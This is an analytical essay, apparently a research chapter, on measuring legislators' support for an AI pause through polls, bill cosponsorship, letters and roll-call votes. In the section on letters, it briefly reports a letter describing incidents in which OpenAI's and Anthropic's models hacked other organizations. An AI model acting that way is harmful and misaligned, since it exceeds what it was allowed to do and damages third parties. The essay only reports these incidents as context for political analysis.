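Only 7% of respondents neither supported nor opposed the proposal, which its sponsors had announced six days earlier. Most respondents probably knew only what the pollster told them about it, so some answers may not reflect real opinions. The reported question also combined the pause with the ban, so a voter who wanted to prohibit superintelligence but keep improving today's chatbots could not support the ban without also supporting the pause.

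Another comparison suggests that the wording raised support. In the Associated Press-NORC poll a month later, about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with the 63% who backed a pause and a ban in this poll. The polls sampled different groups, adults and likely voters, but some Republicans probably liked the idea of banning dangerous machines without being unhappy about the current pace.

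For someone studying officials, the poll is mainly evidence about the public pressure on them. If it is roughly right, cosponsoring the bill was popular, so a member's signature is weaker evidence of their private views. It would also be harder to attribute the lack of a Republican cosponsor to the views of Republican voters.

### Letters that ask for less

Six weeks before the bill, Casar had organized a letter that committed its signers to much less. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, on 10 August to call for immediate open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. They described the recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked other organizations as a possible "canary in the coal mine", and warned that AI could put millions of Americans out of work.

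Nineteen members signed, including Casar, and all were Democrats. One of them, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents the District of Columbia and cannot vote on the final passage of bills.

The letter does not mention a pause. It presents the lack of regulation as a problem, but someone who wanted only better security at AI companies could sign it, and so could someone who wanted to shut them down. The signers also complain that Congress has "completely failed" to respond to AI, a complaint that Democrats could make with little political risk while Republicans ran both chambers.

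Comparing the letter's signers with the bill's cosponsors would be more informative than either list alone. Ansari signed the letter and then backed the bill, so her public commitment grew. Ro Khanna also signed the letter. Roll Call reports that when the sponsors unveiled their bill, he issued a statement calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". In that statement, as in his answer to Axios in August, he expressed concern about AI without endorsing a halt. A member who signs the letter but not the bill may want only hearings, or may want a pause but dislike this version of it.

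ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a similar request from September, when ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. A Republican's signature is somewhat better evidence of concern than a Democrat's, because Republicans who signed were asking their own party's leaders to do something they had not done. Even so, a signature shows support for oversight, which most supporters would distinguish from slowing AI.

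### Sobel's bill and amendment NC12

British MPs have had similar opportunities. Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill a few weeks before the American one. It defines the systems it targets by what they could do to the state, rather than by comparing them with human intelligence. According to Pinsent Masons, it would curb systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. It would also restrict precursors, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. A coder should mark the bill as favouring restraint.

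Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one from an MP who is not acting for the government. Such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time and the government usually doesn't support them. The number of supporters named on one is also a poor measure of its popularity, since Commons practice lets the MP presenting a bill name at most eleven. A bill in the US House of Representatives can have hundreds of cosponsors, so the two totals aren't comparable.

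On 18 March 2026, before Sobel introduced his own bill, he and other MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to a government bill on cyber security. lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI helped to draft it. NC12 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency", defined as a situation with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious harm to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

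This is a power to stop AI once something has gone wrong or is about to. Until then, companies could build systems as fast as they liked, so NC12 belongs in the table with the FRONTIER Act, not with Sobel's own bill. A count of his initiatives would not show that he asked his colleagues for far more in the second than in the first.

Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, cosponsored NC12. They included John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative. Such different politicians are unlikely to have been following the same party line or trying to please the same voters, so positioning is a less convincing explanation of the list as a whole.

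The list has only eleven names, though. Even if all of them had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be a quarter of the 44 MPs named on its page. The House had not considered the amendment when lgonza and the co-author wrote in May. They nevertheless describe its tabling as the first time Parliament had "considered" such powers. Tabling an amendment shows only that its sponsors want the House to consider it.

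### What a signature costs

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the Sanders-Casar bill long odds in a Republican Congress and treated it as a guide to how progressives were approaching AI before the midterms and the 2028 presidential race. Members can cosponsor a bill with almost no chance of passing without having to answer for its effects, such as layoffs at a company in their district that the pause would have bankrupted. That makes cosponsorship well suited to what Mayhew called position taking.

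When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban AI superintelligence, they said it should be a top Democratic priority if the party won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A politician who wanted a pause would say this, and so would one who wanted to excite progressive voters six weeks before an election.

A count of cosponsors gives every signature equal weight, but even a bill with no chance of passing can hurt a signer politically if the people who matter to her dislike it. The day before the bill was unveiled, Trump told the United Nations that he would "only encourage superintelligence". A Republican cosponsor would have been contradicting her party's president on an issue he had chosen to raise there, so her signature would be strong evidence of sincere belief. A Democrat in a close race might have feared the AI industry's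 super PACs. For a progressive in a safe seat, signing carried little political risk and may even have helped.

lgonza and the co-author rank British campaigns partly by how much they asked of politicians. They put signing an early day motion, a formal statement of opinion that MPs can add their names to, at the low end, and publicly backing specific legislation at the high end, because it may put a career at risk. The ranking is sensible as a rule of thumb, but it goes by the type of document. An MP may risk less by supporting a bill that nobody expects to pass than by signing a motion that embarrasses her party leader.

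Signatures that take little effort can still have consequences. According to Friends of the Earth, its campaign for a climate law collected the signatures of 412 MPs (64% of the House) on an early day motion, and the government included a climate bill in its program 18 months after the campaign began. Few of those signatures would have shown much about an individual MP's convictions, but ministers could infer from the total that a bill would meet little resistance.

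### Members who have not signed

As with ControlAI's statement, a missing name does not show opposition. Party leaders may also have advised a member to stay off the bill until after an election. Even outsiders who take superintelligence seriously held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China to end the AI race. If Steinhauser were in Congress, his name would be missing from the bill, and a coder who counted that as opposition would wrongly group him with people who want to speed up AI development.

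The number of sincere supporters could be many times the number of signatures:

signatures = private supporters × share asked × share of those willing to sign + signers who don't believe in it

Suppose 90 House members privately favor a pause, a third of them have been asked to cosponsor a bill, and half of those asked are willing. The bill would get 15 cosponsors, assuming nobody signs without favoring a pause. It would also get 15 if only 15 members favored a pause and all of them were asked and willing.

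The share of members asked to sponsor a bill could easily be small. lgonza and a co-author report that by May 2026, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress, or 3% of the voting membership, in about nine months, though its staff had also met aides in more than 90 offices. Other groups have since joined the effort, including Food & Water Watch, whose petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* asks people to tell their members to support the bill. Researchers could learn much more from the names missing from a bill if a campaign published which offices it had contacted and how each replied.

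### When they signed, and what else they did

When a member cosponsors a bill gives some idea of whom the member wants to reach. In *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (1996), the political scientists Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel used timing to compare two explanations of why members cosponsor bills. Members may be taking positions for voters, or they may be signaling to colleagues, who have too little time to study every bill and can learn something from who supports it. Kessler and Krehbiel concluded that the timing fitted signaling to colleagues better.

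A voter will hardly notice whether her representative cosponsored an AI bill in the first week or the sixth month, as long as it was before the election. Other legislators do notice, because they see early signatures while they are still deciding. An undecided moderate learns little when progressives sign a progressive's bill on the first day, but she would learn a lot if a conservative from the Armed Services Committee signed it then. So early signing suggests that a member is trying to influence other legislators, not just putting on a display for voters. It doesn't prove that she believes in the bill, since she may be helping an ally or repaying a favor.

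To count as early, support has to come early in the debate as well as early in the life of the bill. Data for Progress published its poll two weeks before Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, so even original cosponsors could have known that voters liked it. Sanders's data center bill of March 2026 is better evidence in this respect because he introduced it alone, only months after most Democrats had rejected the idea.

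Repeated effort strengthens the inference further, because drafting bills and recruiting supporters take time that a member could spend on other work. But persistence alone doesn't show which belief motivates the member. Sanders has also proposed that the public own half of America's AI companies and that every American receive a $1,000 dividend, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. His record could reflect fear of superintelligence, a decades-old distrust of large corporations with AI as the latest example, or quite possibly both.

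Committee work is more demanding than signing on to a bill, because it can involve requesting hearings, questioning witnesses and bargaining over amendments. Most bills never get that far. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* tracks a Senate bill that would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Only one of the 28 members of the Commerce Committee had cosponsored it, and the tracker shows no action after its referral in September 2025. None of the other 27 had publicly taken up the bill in committee, where it most needed support, though they did not necessarily oppose it.

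Ansari sits on two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee, which received the Sanders-Casar bill. At the April roundtable, she raised concerns about AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. By September she was backing a pause, and the day after the Democrats won both chambers in November, she said it should top their agenda "on day 1". She may have become more frightened of AI or noticed what voters wanted.

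Either way, cosponsoring the bill will be better evidence of a Democrat's support in the new Congress. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, so Democrats who sign can no longer count on Republicans to prevent a vote, although Trump could still veto the bill. If members who cosponsored it in September decline to do so again in January, researchers will have a reason to doubt that they meant it the first time.

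## Recorded votes

Legislators can avoid taking a position on an AI pause by not cosponsoring a bill for one. Roll-call votes are harder to avoid because the clerk records each member's choice by name, and absences are visible. Political scientists have long used these votes to estimate legislators' positions. But the best-known votes on AI were about who may regulate it, and no legislature appears to have voted on slowing frontier development.

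### What one vote reveals

The standard way to interpret votes is the spatial model, which places legislators and policies on a line. Each legislator has an ideal point, the policy she likes best, and votes for whichever of two options is nearer to it. Suppose the line runs from 0 (no limits on AI) to 10 (a complete halt to frontier development). Current law is at 1, and a bill would move it to 5:

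midpoint = (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3

Everyone votes yes if their ideal point is above 3 and no if it is below 3. A yes could come from someone at 4 who wants safety tests or from someone at 10 who wants a halt. The vote shows only which side of the midpoint each person is on.

A second vote with a different midpoint narrows the range. If another bill would move the law from 1 to 9, the midpoint is 5, and a legislator who votes yes on the first bill and no on the second must be between 3 and 5. Programs such as NOMINATE, which political scientists use to estimate ideal points in Congress, apply this logic to thousands of votes and allow for some errors. These programs would need votes on AI with midpoints at several places along the line to tell supporters of testing from supporters of a pause.

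Legislators rarely get such a series of choices, because party leaders usually have agenda control, the power to decide which proposals come to a vote and in what form. If leaders schedule only the bill at 5, the legislators at 4 and 10 will have identical records.

Members sometimes force votes that their leaders would rather avoid, often to embarrass opponents. During the Senate's debate on a budget bill on 30 June 2025, Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed removing tax cuts for people earning more than $1 billion a year. He told Republicans that voting no would make "a really good ad" in the 2026 elections. Thom Tillis, a Republican, called such motions "gimmicks" for getting "a show vote" (Congressional Record, 2025).

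A vote on a large package may not reveal what a member thinks of any one clause. Suppose a member values the tax cuts in a budget bill at +8 and an AI clause in it at −3. The total is +5, so she votes yes. Her vote shows that she favored the bill overall, but she would have voted the same way if she had loved the AI clause or never heard of it.

Party discipline can make votes on different subjects look the same. In one budget debate, Senator Alex Padilla moved to stop the bill from adding to the deficit, and Senator Michael Bennet moved to expand the child tax credit. The Congressional Record shows the same 47 senators voting for both motions and the same 53 voting against. Rand Paul, a Republican who has long campaigned against deficits, voted against the deficit motion. Either motion would have sent his party's main bill back to committee, which was probably what mattered to most Republicans.

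Votes in the British House of Commons can mislead researchers even more. In *UK OC OK?* (2007), Arthur Spirling and Iain McLean examined optimal classification, a method that orders legislators so that the fewest votes are misclassified, and found that it ranked modern MPs misleadingly. Left-wing Labour MPs sometimes rebelled against their own government's bills because they found them too right-wing. Conservatives voted against the same bills because they were the opposition, sometimes regardless of what the bills contained. Because the two groups voted together on these bills, the method placed the rebels closer to the Conservatives than it placed loyal Labour MPs.

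Votes on AI could easily lead to the same error. If a British government proposed modest testing rules, an MP who wanted a pause might vote against them because she feared that a weak law would reduce pressure for a stronger one. Her vote would look the same as that of a colleague who thought AI needed no rules.

### A clause that one member had not noticed

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. AlterNet's *'Bring back shame'* reports that the bill ran to more than 1,000 pages and passed by a single vote.

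Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the Big Beautiful Bill. In a 3 June post reproduced by the Washington Examiner, she said she had not known about its AI section, on pages 278–279, and would have voted no if she had. Two days later, while chairing a House hearing on AI, she said, "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. FOX 13 News' *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill over AI* reports that she attributed her vote to trust in her Republican colleagues.

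If her account is true, a researcher who coded every yes vote as support for blocking state AI laws would therefore have misclassified at least one member. Her account is plausible because the bill was so long. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, said much the same about an unrelated clause on judges' power to punish contempt of court, according to *After muscling their bill through House some Republicans have regrets*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. But claiming ignorance is also convenient for a member whose vote proved unpopular.

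Greene's claim that she would have voted no is harder to fully believe. The House first passed the bill by one vote, so her no would have defeated the president's most important bill over a two-page clause. She promised to vote no if the clause was still there when the bill came back from the Senate, but the Senate removed it, so she never had to choose. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the House passed the final version by 218 to 214 on 3 July.

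Her objection was mostly about the power of the states, but she added that AI was developing rapidly and that "even the experts warn they have no idea what it may be capable of". Her explanation is some evidence of worry about AI, although her vote suggested the opposite.

### Ninety-nine senators with different reasons

The Senate voted on the AI clause separately, which should have made the result easier to interpret. Early on 1 July, it adopted an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to strike the clause from the bill. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) records the vote as 99 yeas to 1 nay.

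The vote concerned the Senate's version, not the House's proposal. The Senate's version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Ted Cruz, who led the effort to block state laws, had agreed with Blackburn on a milder version lasting five years. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that she abandoned the deal before the vote, and the Daily Digest lists the compromise as withdrawn. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes the clause as already cut to five years, but the Senate never adopted that change.

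Cruz then voted to remove the clause he had championed, as MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports. The official tally supports this. All 100 senators voted, only one voted nay, and that senator was Tillis. (MeriTalk calls Tillis "the single yes vote", a reminder to check what a yes means before coding it. Here a yea was a vote against the ban.)

Cruz very probably had not changed his mind about state AI laws within hours. The clause was already going to fail, because all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it and only four Republicans were needed to strike it. Axios reports that several Republicans had objections. A vote to keep the clause would only have put a senator on record against her own state's laws. The 99 senators who voted to strike it therefore probably include many Republicans who would have kept the ban if their votes could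 have saved it.

Tillis had less to lose because he had just announced that he would not run again. He said this gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. His vote may have been one of the more sincere that night, but it does not show how many colleagues privately agreed with him.

Senators who wanted the ban removed had various reasons, few of which concerned the pace of AI development. Some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws or worried about losing grants for internet access. Blackburn said the clause could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not oppose overriding state laws in principle, but wanted Congress to pass national rules on child safety and privacy first. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who cosponsored the amendment, said it would protect state laws on robocalls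 and deepfakes. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she also said the amendment would allow work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

Cantwell's statement is the clearest reason not to count the vote as support for restraint. She helped to defeat the ban and presented its defeat as a step toward faster American progress. The defeat left the law unchanged, so companies could go on training more powerful models. A senator who wanted a national pause and one who wanted only a state law against deepfakes would both have voted to strike the ban. The House vote is even weaker evidence of attitudes toward restraint, because members were voting on the whole budget.

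In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues ask why so many leaders of both parties were "on the same page on the issue of AI regulation". They compare the vote with their own April 2025 poll, in which 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, supported strict regulation. They leave the senators' motives open with the phrase "whatever motivated lawmakers", but the comparison still suggests that senators shared the public's fears. The vote shows only that 99 senators wanted to remove the clause or thought it was not worth defending.

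Statistical methods cannot recover more information from such a lopsided result. A vote shows only which side of the midpoint each legislator is on, and here everyone except Tillis was on the same side. NOMINATE normally discards votes in which the smaller side has less than 2.5% of the total.

Advocacy groups' scorecards, which grade legislators on selected votes, usually ignore these problems. A group that scored the Senate vote as "pro-safety" would give Cruz, Cantwell and Bernie Sanders the same full marks. Choosing closer votes would spread the grades out, but it can also distort them. The political scientist James Snyder showed in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992) that when a group picks votes that divide legislators at nearly the same point, moderates on either side of that point receive grades close to 0 or 100. The group's choice of votes also reflects its own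 aims, so a scorecard is useful for learning what the group wants from legislators. Legislators who care about their grades may vote to improve them, which makes those votes less informative about belief.

### The same legislators, different bills

State legislatures have voted on AI more often than Congress, and the results depend heavily on the bill. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators and also traced the history of AI laws in three states by reading testimony and reviewing committee and floor votes. They describe four cases, one of which covers two Illinois laws.

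| Law | Main requirement | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI analyzes video interviews for jobs | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | A small group of Republicans opposed |
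| Colorado, 2021 | Tests and reports on discrimination by insurers' algorithms | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition by public bodies | Support from both parties |

Idaho's unanimous vote hid disagreement over the original bill, which required proof that the tools were free of bias and only narrowly passed in committee. Some opponents denied that the tools were racially biased. Others, including a representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers, said that cash bail was the greater injustice and that the bill would obstruct its reform. The Republican sponsor dropped the bias requirement and kept the transparency provisions, which everyone could accept.

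The head of the trade association for companies that insure bail bonds was central to drafting the bill and testified for it. Risk assessments threaten those companies' business because judges who rely on them may release more defendants without bail. Some legislators may have voted yes because they distrusted secret algorithms, and others because they wanted to protect the bail business.

The Illinois Republicans who accepted the first law but opposed the second may not have changed their minds. Suppose a Republican's ideal point is 3 on a ten-point scale of regulation, there is no law at first (0), and the notice requirement is at 2. The midpoint between 0 and 2 is 1, which is below her ideal point, so she votes yes. If the reporting requirement would then move the law from 2 to 6, the midpoint is 4, which is above her ideal point, so she votes no. Her opinion has stayed at 3, but a graph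 of the votes would make it look as if Republicans had turned against AI regulation.

The two Colorado laws were only a year apart, and some vocal Republican opponents of the first supported the second. The insurance bill set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, a familiar kind of partisan conflict. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry group and one from Clearview AI. Jacobson and colleagues also credit the decision to cover schools as well as the police, which made the bill look less like an ordinary dispute about crime. The bills differ in so many ways that it is impossible to say which difference mattered most. But the legislators' general attitude toward AI can't explain why they voted differently on the two bills.

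The facial recognition law temporarily stopped police and public schools from buying new tools, but it did not restrain AI development. Companies could still develop those tools and sell them elsewhere.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, because such bills leave fuller records. They acknowledge that this excludes cases where partisan conflict may have prevented a law from passing. Their histories show how parties came to agree or disagree on successful bills, but may make AI look less divisive than it was.

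### Thirty-two votes on state AI bills

A larger study reached similar conclusions about party. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) matched AI bills listed by the National Conference of State Legislatures with recorded votes, mainly on final passage. They found 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022, with more than 1,700 individual votes.

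Two coders read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. Most of the other bills, such as one in Utah creating a partnership between universities and companies, were about economic growth.

The researchers then estimated how the probability of a yes vote varied with a legislator's party, ideology and committee membership, and with state conditions such as income and unemployment. They measured ideology using existing ideal points on a scale from about −3 to 3. Some of their models also allowed for differences between states and between bills that the other variables did not capture.

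On consumer protection bills, the predicted probability of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. More conservative legislators were also less likely to support these bills, after accounting for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference. The researchers had thought conservatives might favor bills to promote the AI industry, but found no such pattern.

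The 16-point gap is easy to overstate, because a large majority of Republicans voted for consumer protection, as did nearly all Democrats. Parinandi and colleagues point out that bills reaching a final vote usually pass. Leaders tend to hold back bills that their own members would reject, so the estimates are also limited as a measure of the parties in general. Only 27 of the 181 AI bills on the list became law. If Republican leaders had allowed votes on the bills their members most disliked, the gap might have been much larger.

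The 1,700 votes also contain less information than 1,700 separate opinions would, because many legislators were voting on the same bills and hearing the same arguments. When the researchers adjusted for this, the links between votes on consumer protection bills and legislators' party and ideology remained.

They also report that AI votes became more partisan. At first, AI bills divided the parties less than other bills did, but by 2022 the average AI vote scored higher on their measure of party unity than the average vote on all subjects. This result is hard to interpret because the formula they print for the measure is half the difference between the sizes of the two parties' margins. A unanimous vote would score zero, but so would a perfect party-line vote, because both parties' margins would be equally large. The formula may be a misprint. If it isn't, a higher score means that one party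 was more united than the other, not that the parties voted against each other.

Another part of the study shows that legislation only weakly reflects attitudes toward AI. States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators worried about appearing to promote a technology that destroys jobs. That explanation is reasonable for unemployment, but the inflation result is weaker because they used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. Their data covered 2017 to 2022, so they had only six inflation values, and much else changed in those years.

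These votes don't measure support for restraint. They predate most of the debate about frontier AI, and neither of the researchers' two categories is specifically for bills that would slow development. A bill to ban superintelligence might well count as consumer protection because it would protect the public from misuse, but the 84% figure doesn't indicate how Republicans would vote on it.

### The missing vote on a pause

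By early December 2026, no national or state legislature appears to have held a recorded vote on pausing or capping frontier AI, though a motion in a smaller chamber could have gone unnoticed. The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in November, and the House of Lords discussed a moratorium in January without voting on one. California's legislature came closer in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down, but developers who complied could have kept building larger models.

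The lack of a vote on a pause could mean that hardly any legislators want one, or that many do but party leaders disagree. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party in the US House uses its power mainly to block votes on bills that most of its own members oppose.

Suppose the House has 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, and that 75 of the Republicans and 150 of the Democrats favor a bill to pause AI development. The bill has 225 supporters, a majority. But about two-thirds of Republicans oppose it, so a Republican Speaker who scheduled a vote would divide his party, and the bill would probably pass against the wishes of most of its members. He would leave the bill in committee, as he would if only 20 members supported it, and the public record would be the same in both cases.

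House members can force a vote with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. The signatures are public, so the 75 Republicans in this example would have to openly defy their leaders before knowing whether the petition would succeed. A petition that fails or is never filed is therefore only weak evidence that the measure lacks majority support.

Senators can sometimes get around the leadership by proposing amendments to a budget bill. They can offer many, and even one that breaks the rules can lead to a recorded vote. During the 2025 debate, Jeff Merkley proposed an amendment against corruption involving cryptocurrency. A colleague objected that it broke the budget rules, and the Senate voted 47 to 53 against waiving them. Supporters of an AI pause could have sought a vote the same way, but the Daily Digest lists no such amendment. This suggests that no senator considered a vote on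 a pause worth forcing in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about attitudes in late 2026, because both AI and the politics around it had changed so much by then.

British backbenchers have fewer opportunities to get a vote. The government controls most of the Commons' time, and the Speaker selects which amendments MPs can debate and vote on. An MP who wants a vote on superintelligence therefore needs the cooperation of people who may prefer to avoid the subject.

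In 2027, Democratic leaders in the new Congress could schedule the first American vote on an AI pause. A single vote on the whole Sanders-Casar bill, like a vote on any large package, would not show which provisions members supported. Separate votes on amendments would reveal more. If members voted first on a pause that depended on China's agreement, then on an unconditional one, researchers could begin to distinguish members who would slow down only if China did from those who would do so first.

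## Following the same official across settings

Even separate votes on several versions of an AI pause would show only how members voted, not what they would choose if nobody could reward or punish them. Clinton (2012), in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics*, reduces the difficulty to a short equation:

position estimated from votes = true position + pressure

A researcher cannot tell from votes alone how much of a legislator's estimated position comes from pressure. Clinton adds that the pressure probably varies by vote and by member, so the researcher can't measure it on tax bills and subtract it from votes on AI.

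Researchers can partly separate an official's belief from the pressures on her by observing her in two settings where her belief should be the same but the audience, the consequences for her or her party's demands differ. To do this, they need a defensible assumption about the pressure in at least one of the settings.

### Questionnaire answers and votes

Project Vote Smart, an American voter information group, asks candidates for office where they stand on policy issues and publishes their answers. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001), in *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, compared House members' votes with the answers they had given in the 1996 and 1998 elections. For a single roll call, the simplest regression of this kind is

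probability of voting yes = a + b × preference + c × party

Preference is a score that summarizes the member's questionnaire answers, and party is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat. The coefficient b shows how closely votes follow the answers. The coefficient c is the difference in voting between a Republican and a Democrat who gave the same answers. If the Democrat had a 70% chance of voting for an AI testing bill and the Republican a 40% chance, c would be −30 percentage points.

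Ansolabehere and colleagues found that both preferences and party helped predict votes in the three Congresses from 1993 to 1998, but that party had an independent effect on only about 40% of roll calls. Party mattered most often on close votes, procedural votes and issues central to the parties. It mattered least often on questions of conscience, such as abortion, and on issues outside the main left-right divide, such as gun control.

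An AI pause may also fall outside that divide, since about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. If so, early votes on a pause could follow members' own views fairly closely. But a vote on the Sanders-Casar bill might be close, and its sponsors want it to be a party priority, so it could also be the kind of vote on which party matters most.

The main objection to using the questionnaire is that candidates knew voters would see their answers. Suppose a candidate's belief about a pause is +6 on a scale from −10 to +10. Her answers put her at +3 because her party and donors dislike the idea, and she later votes as if she were at +1. The comparison would treat +3 as her preference and attribute only the drop from +3 to +1 to pressure. This method can't detect pressure that affects answers and votes equally, so the 40% figure could be too low.

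Some of the answers also came after the votes. The Congress elected in 1992 had ended before anyone filled in the 1996 questionnaire, so its members could have chosen answers that matched their voting records.

Noise in the questionnaire has the opposite effect and can make party look too important. Suppose each point of preference raises the chance of a yes by 5 percentage points, the average Democrat and the average Republican are 6 points apart, and party leaders exert no pressure. If half the variation in scores within each party is noise, the regression will estimate b as 2.5 instead of 5 and attribute the missing 2.5 × 6 = 15 percentage points to party.

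*Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress* (Tausanovitch and Warshaw, 2017) examined six measures of candidates' ideology, including ones based on questionnaires, donors and Twitter followers, and found that they rarely agreed within parties. A questionnaire that distinguishes Republicans from Democrats well can still be poor at identifying which Republicans are open to an AI pause.

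### Speeches and votes on a nuclear moratorium

A Swiss debate in 2002 and 2003 is a closer parallel to AI restraint, because legislators were deciding whether to stop building a technology. Two citizens' initiatives proposed a ten-year ban on new nuclear plants and a complete phase-out of nuclear power. The government opposed both and drafted its own law with tougher rules for building plants.

Schwarz, Traber and Benoit (2015), in *Estimating Intra-Party Preferences*, compared what legislators said in this debate with how they voted. They used 66 roll calls and 275 speeches by 30 members of the lower house. They estimated one set of ideal points from the votes and another from word choice in the speeches, using Wordfish. They then compared the results with how each member's canton, or region, voted on the two initiatives in a referendum.

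The ideal points estimated from votes and from speeches correlated at 0.94, mostly because both separated the anti-nuclear left from the pro-nuclear right. On the left, Social Democrats and Greens voted almost identically, but their speeches varied considerably. The speeches gave no sign that any of them secretly favored nuclear power. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that some scored closer to the pro-nuclear side because they used its technical and economic vocabulary.

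The differences between speeches and votes also followed local opinion. Among members of the same party, age and sex with similar voting records, those from more anti-nuclear cantons gave more anti-nuclear speeches. Support for the phase-out ranged from 23% in Aargau, which had three of the country's five reactors, to 52% in Basel-Stadt. The regression implies that this 29-point difference would shift a member's speeches by about 0.46 units (0.016 per point), roughly half the estimated gap between Social Democrats and otherwise similar centrist Christian Democrats. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 30 legislators, and the true shift could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.90 units.

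Local opinion had no significant effect on the votes themselves. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that legislators "tend to vote with their parties but speak to their constituents." On that reading, legislators respond to a different audience when they speak than when they vote, and their speeches are no more sincere than their votes.

The same data also fit a more flattering explanation. A member from Basel-Stadt may dislike nuclear power for the same reasons as her neighbors, say what she thinks in debate, and then vote with her party. The speeches may also have influenced local opinion, since the referendum came two months after the final vote in parliament.

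Following legislators whose constituents changed their minds would help separate these accounts. Geneva's voters, for example, backed a phase-out in 1990 and rejected one in 2003. If a Geneva legislator who served through both debates had also softened her speeches, pressure from voters would be a plausible explanation, although the same events could have persuaded both her and them. Schwarz and colleagues could not make this comparison because they analyzed only speeches in German.

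The method would suit AI data centers, which can bring local tax revenue as nuclear plants do. It would work less well where party leaders decide who speaks. There was little sign that leaders had silenced dissenters in Switzerland, because members of parliament who voted differently from their party were no less likely to take part in the debate.

### Before and after announcing retirement

A legislator who is about to leave politics no longer needs votes or a good committee seat. Jenkins, Crespin and Carson (2003), in *Parties as Procedural Coalitions in Congress*, used this to look for party pressure in the US House between 1975 and 1998. They assumed that three groups of members respond to different things:

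| Member's plans | What influences her votes |
|---|---|
| Running for reelection | Personal preferences, party and constituents |
| Running for higher office | Personal preferences and party |
| Retiring | Personal preferences only |

Jenkins and colleagues estimated each member's ideal point twice, using votes from the last six months of one Congress and the last six months of the next. By the second period, members knew whether they were leaving. Jenkins and colleagues attributed any extra movement by retiring members, compared with members seeking higher office, to the end of party pressure. They found this effect mainly on procedural votes and almost exclusively in the majority party. The procedural result is plausible because voters rarely notice those votes, so leaders have less reason to tolerate dissent on them.

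The crucial assumption is that retirement removes pressure and changes nothing else. But a retiring member may be looking for a job with a lobbying firm or an AI company. She may also be retiring because she had fallen out with her party, in which case her changing views caused the retirement. Members running for the Senate are an imperfect comparison too, because they have a new and larger electorate to please.

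Jenkins and colleagues measured how far each member's estimated position moved, regardless of direction, so errors in the estimates can count as movement. If retiring members skip more votes, their estimated positions will be less precise and will appear to move more even when their views are unchanged. Missed votes would explain the result only if they affected procedural votes more than votes on final passage.

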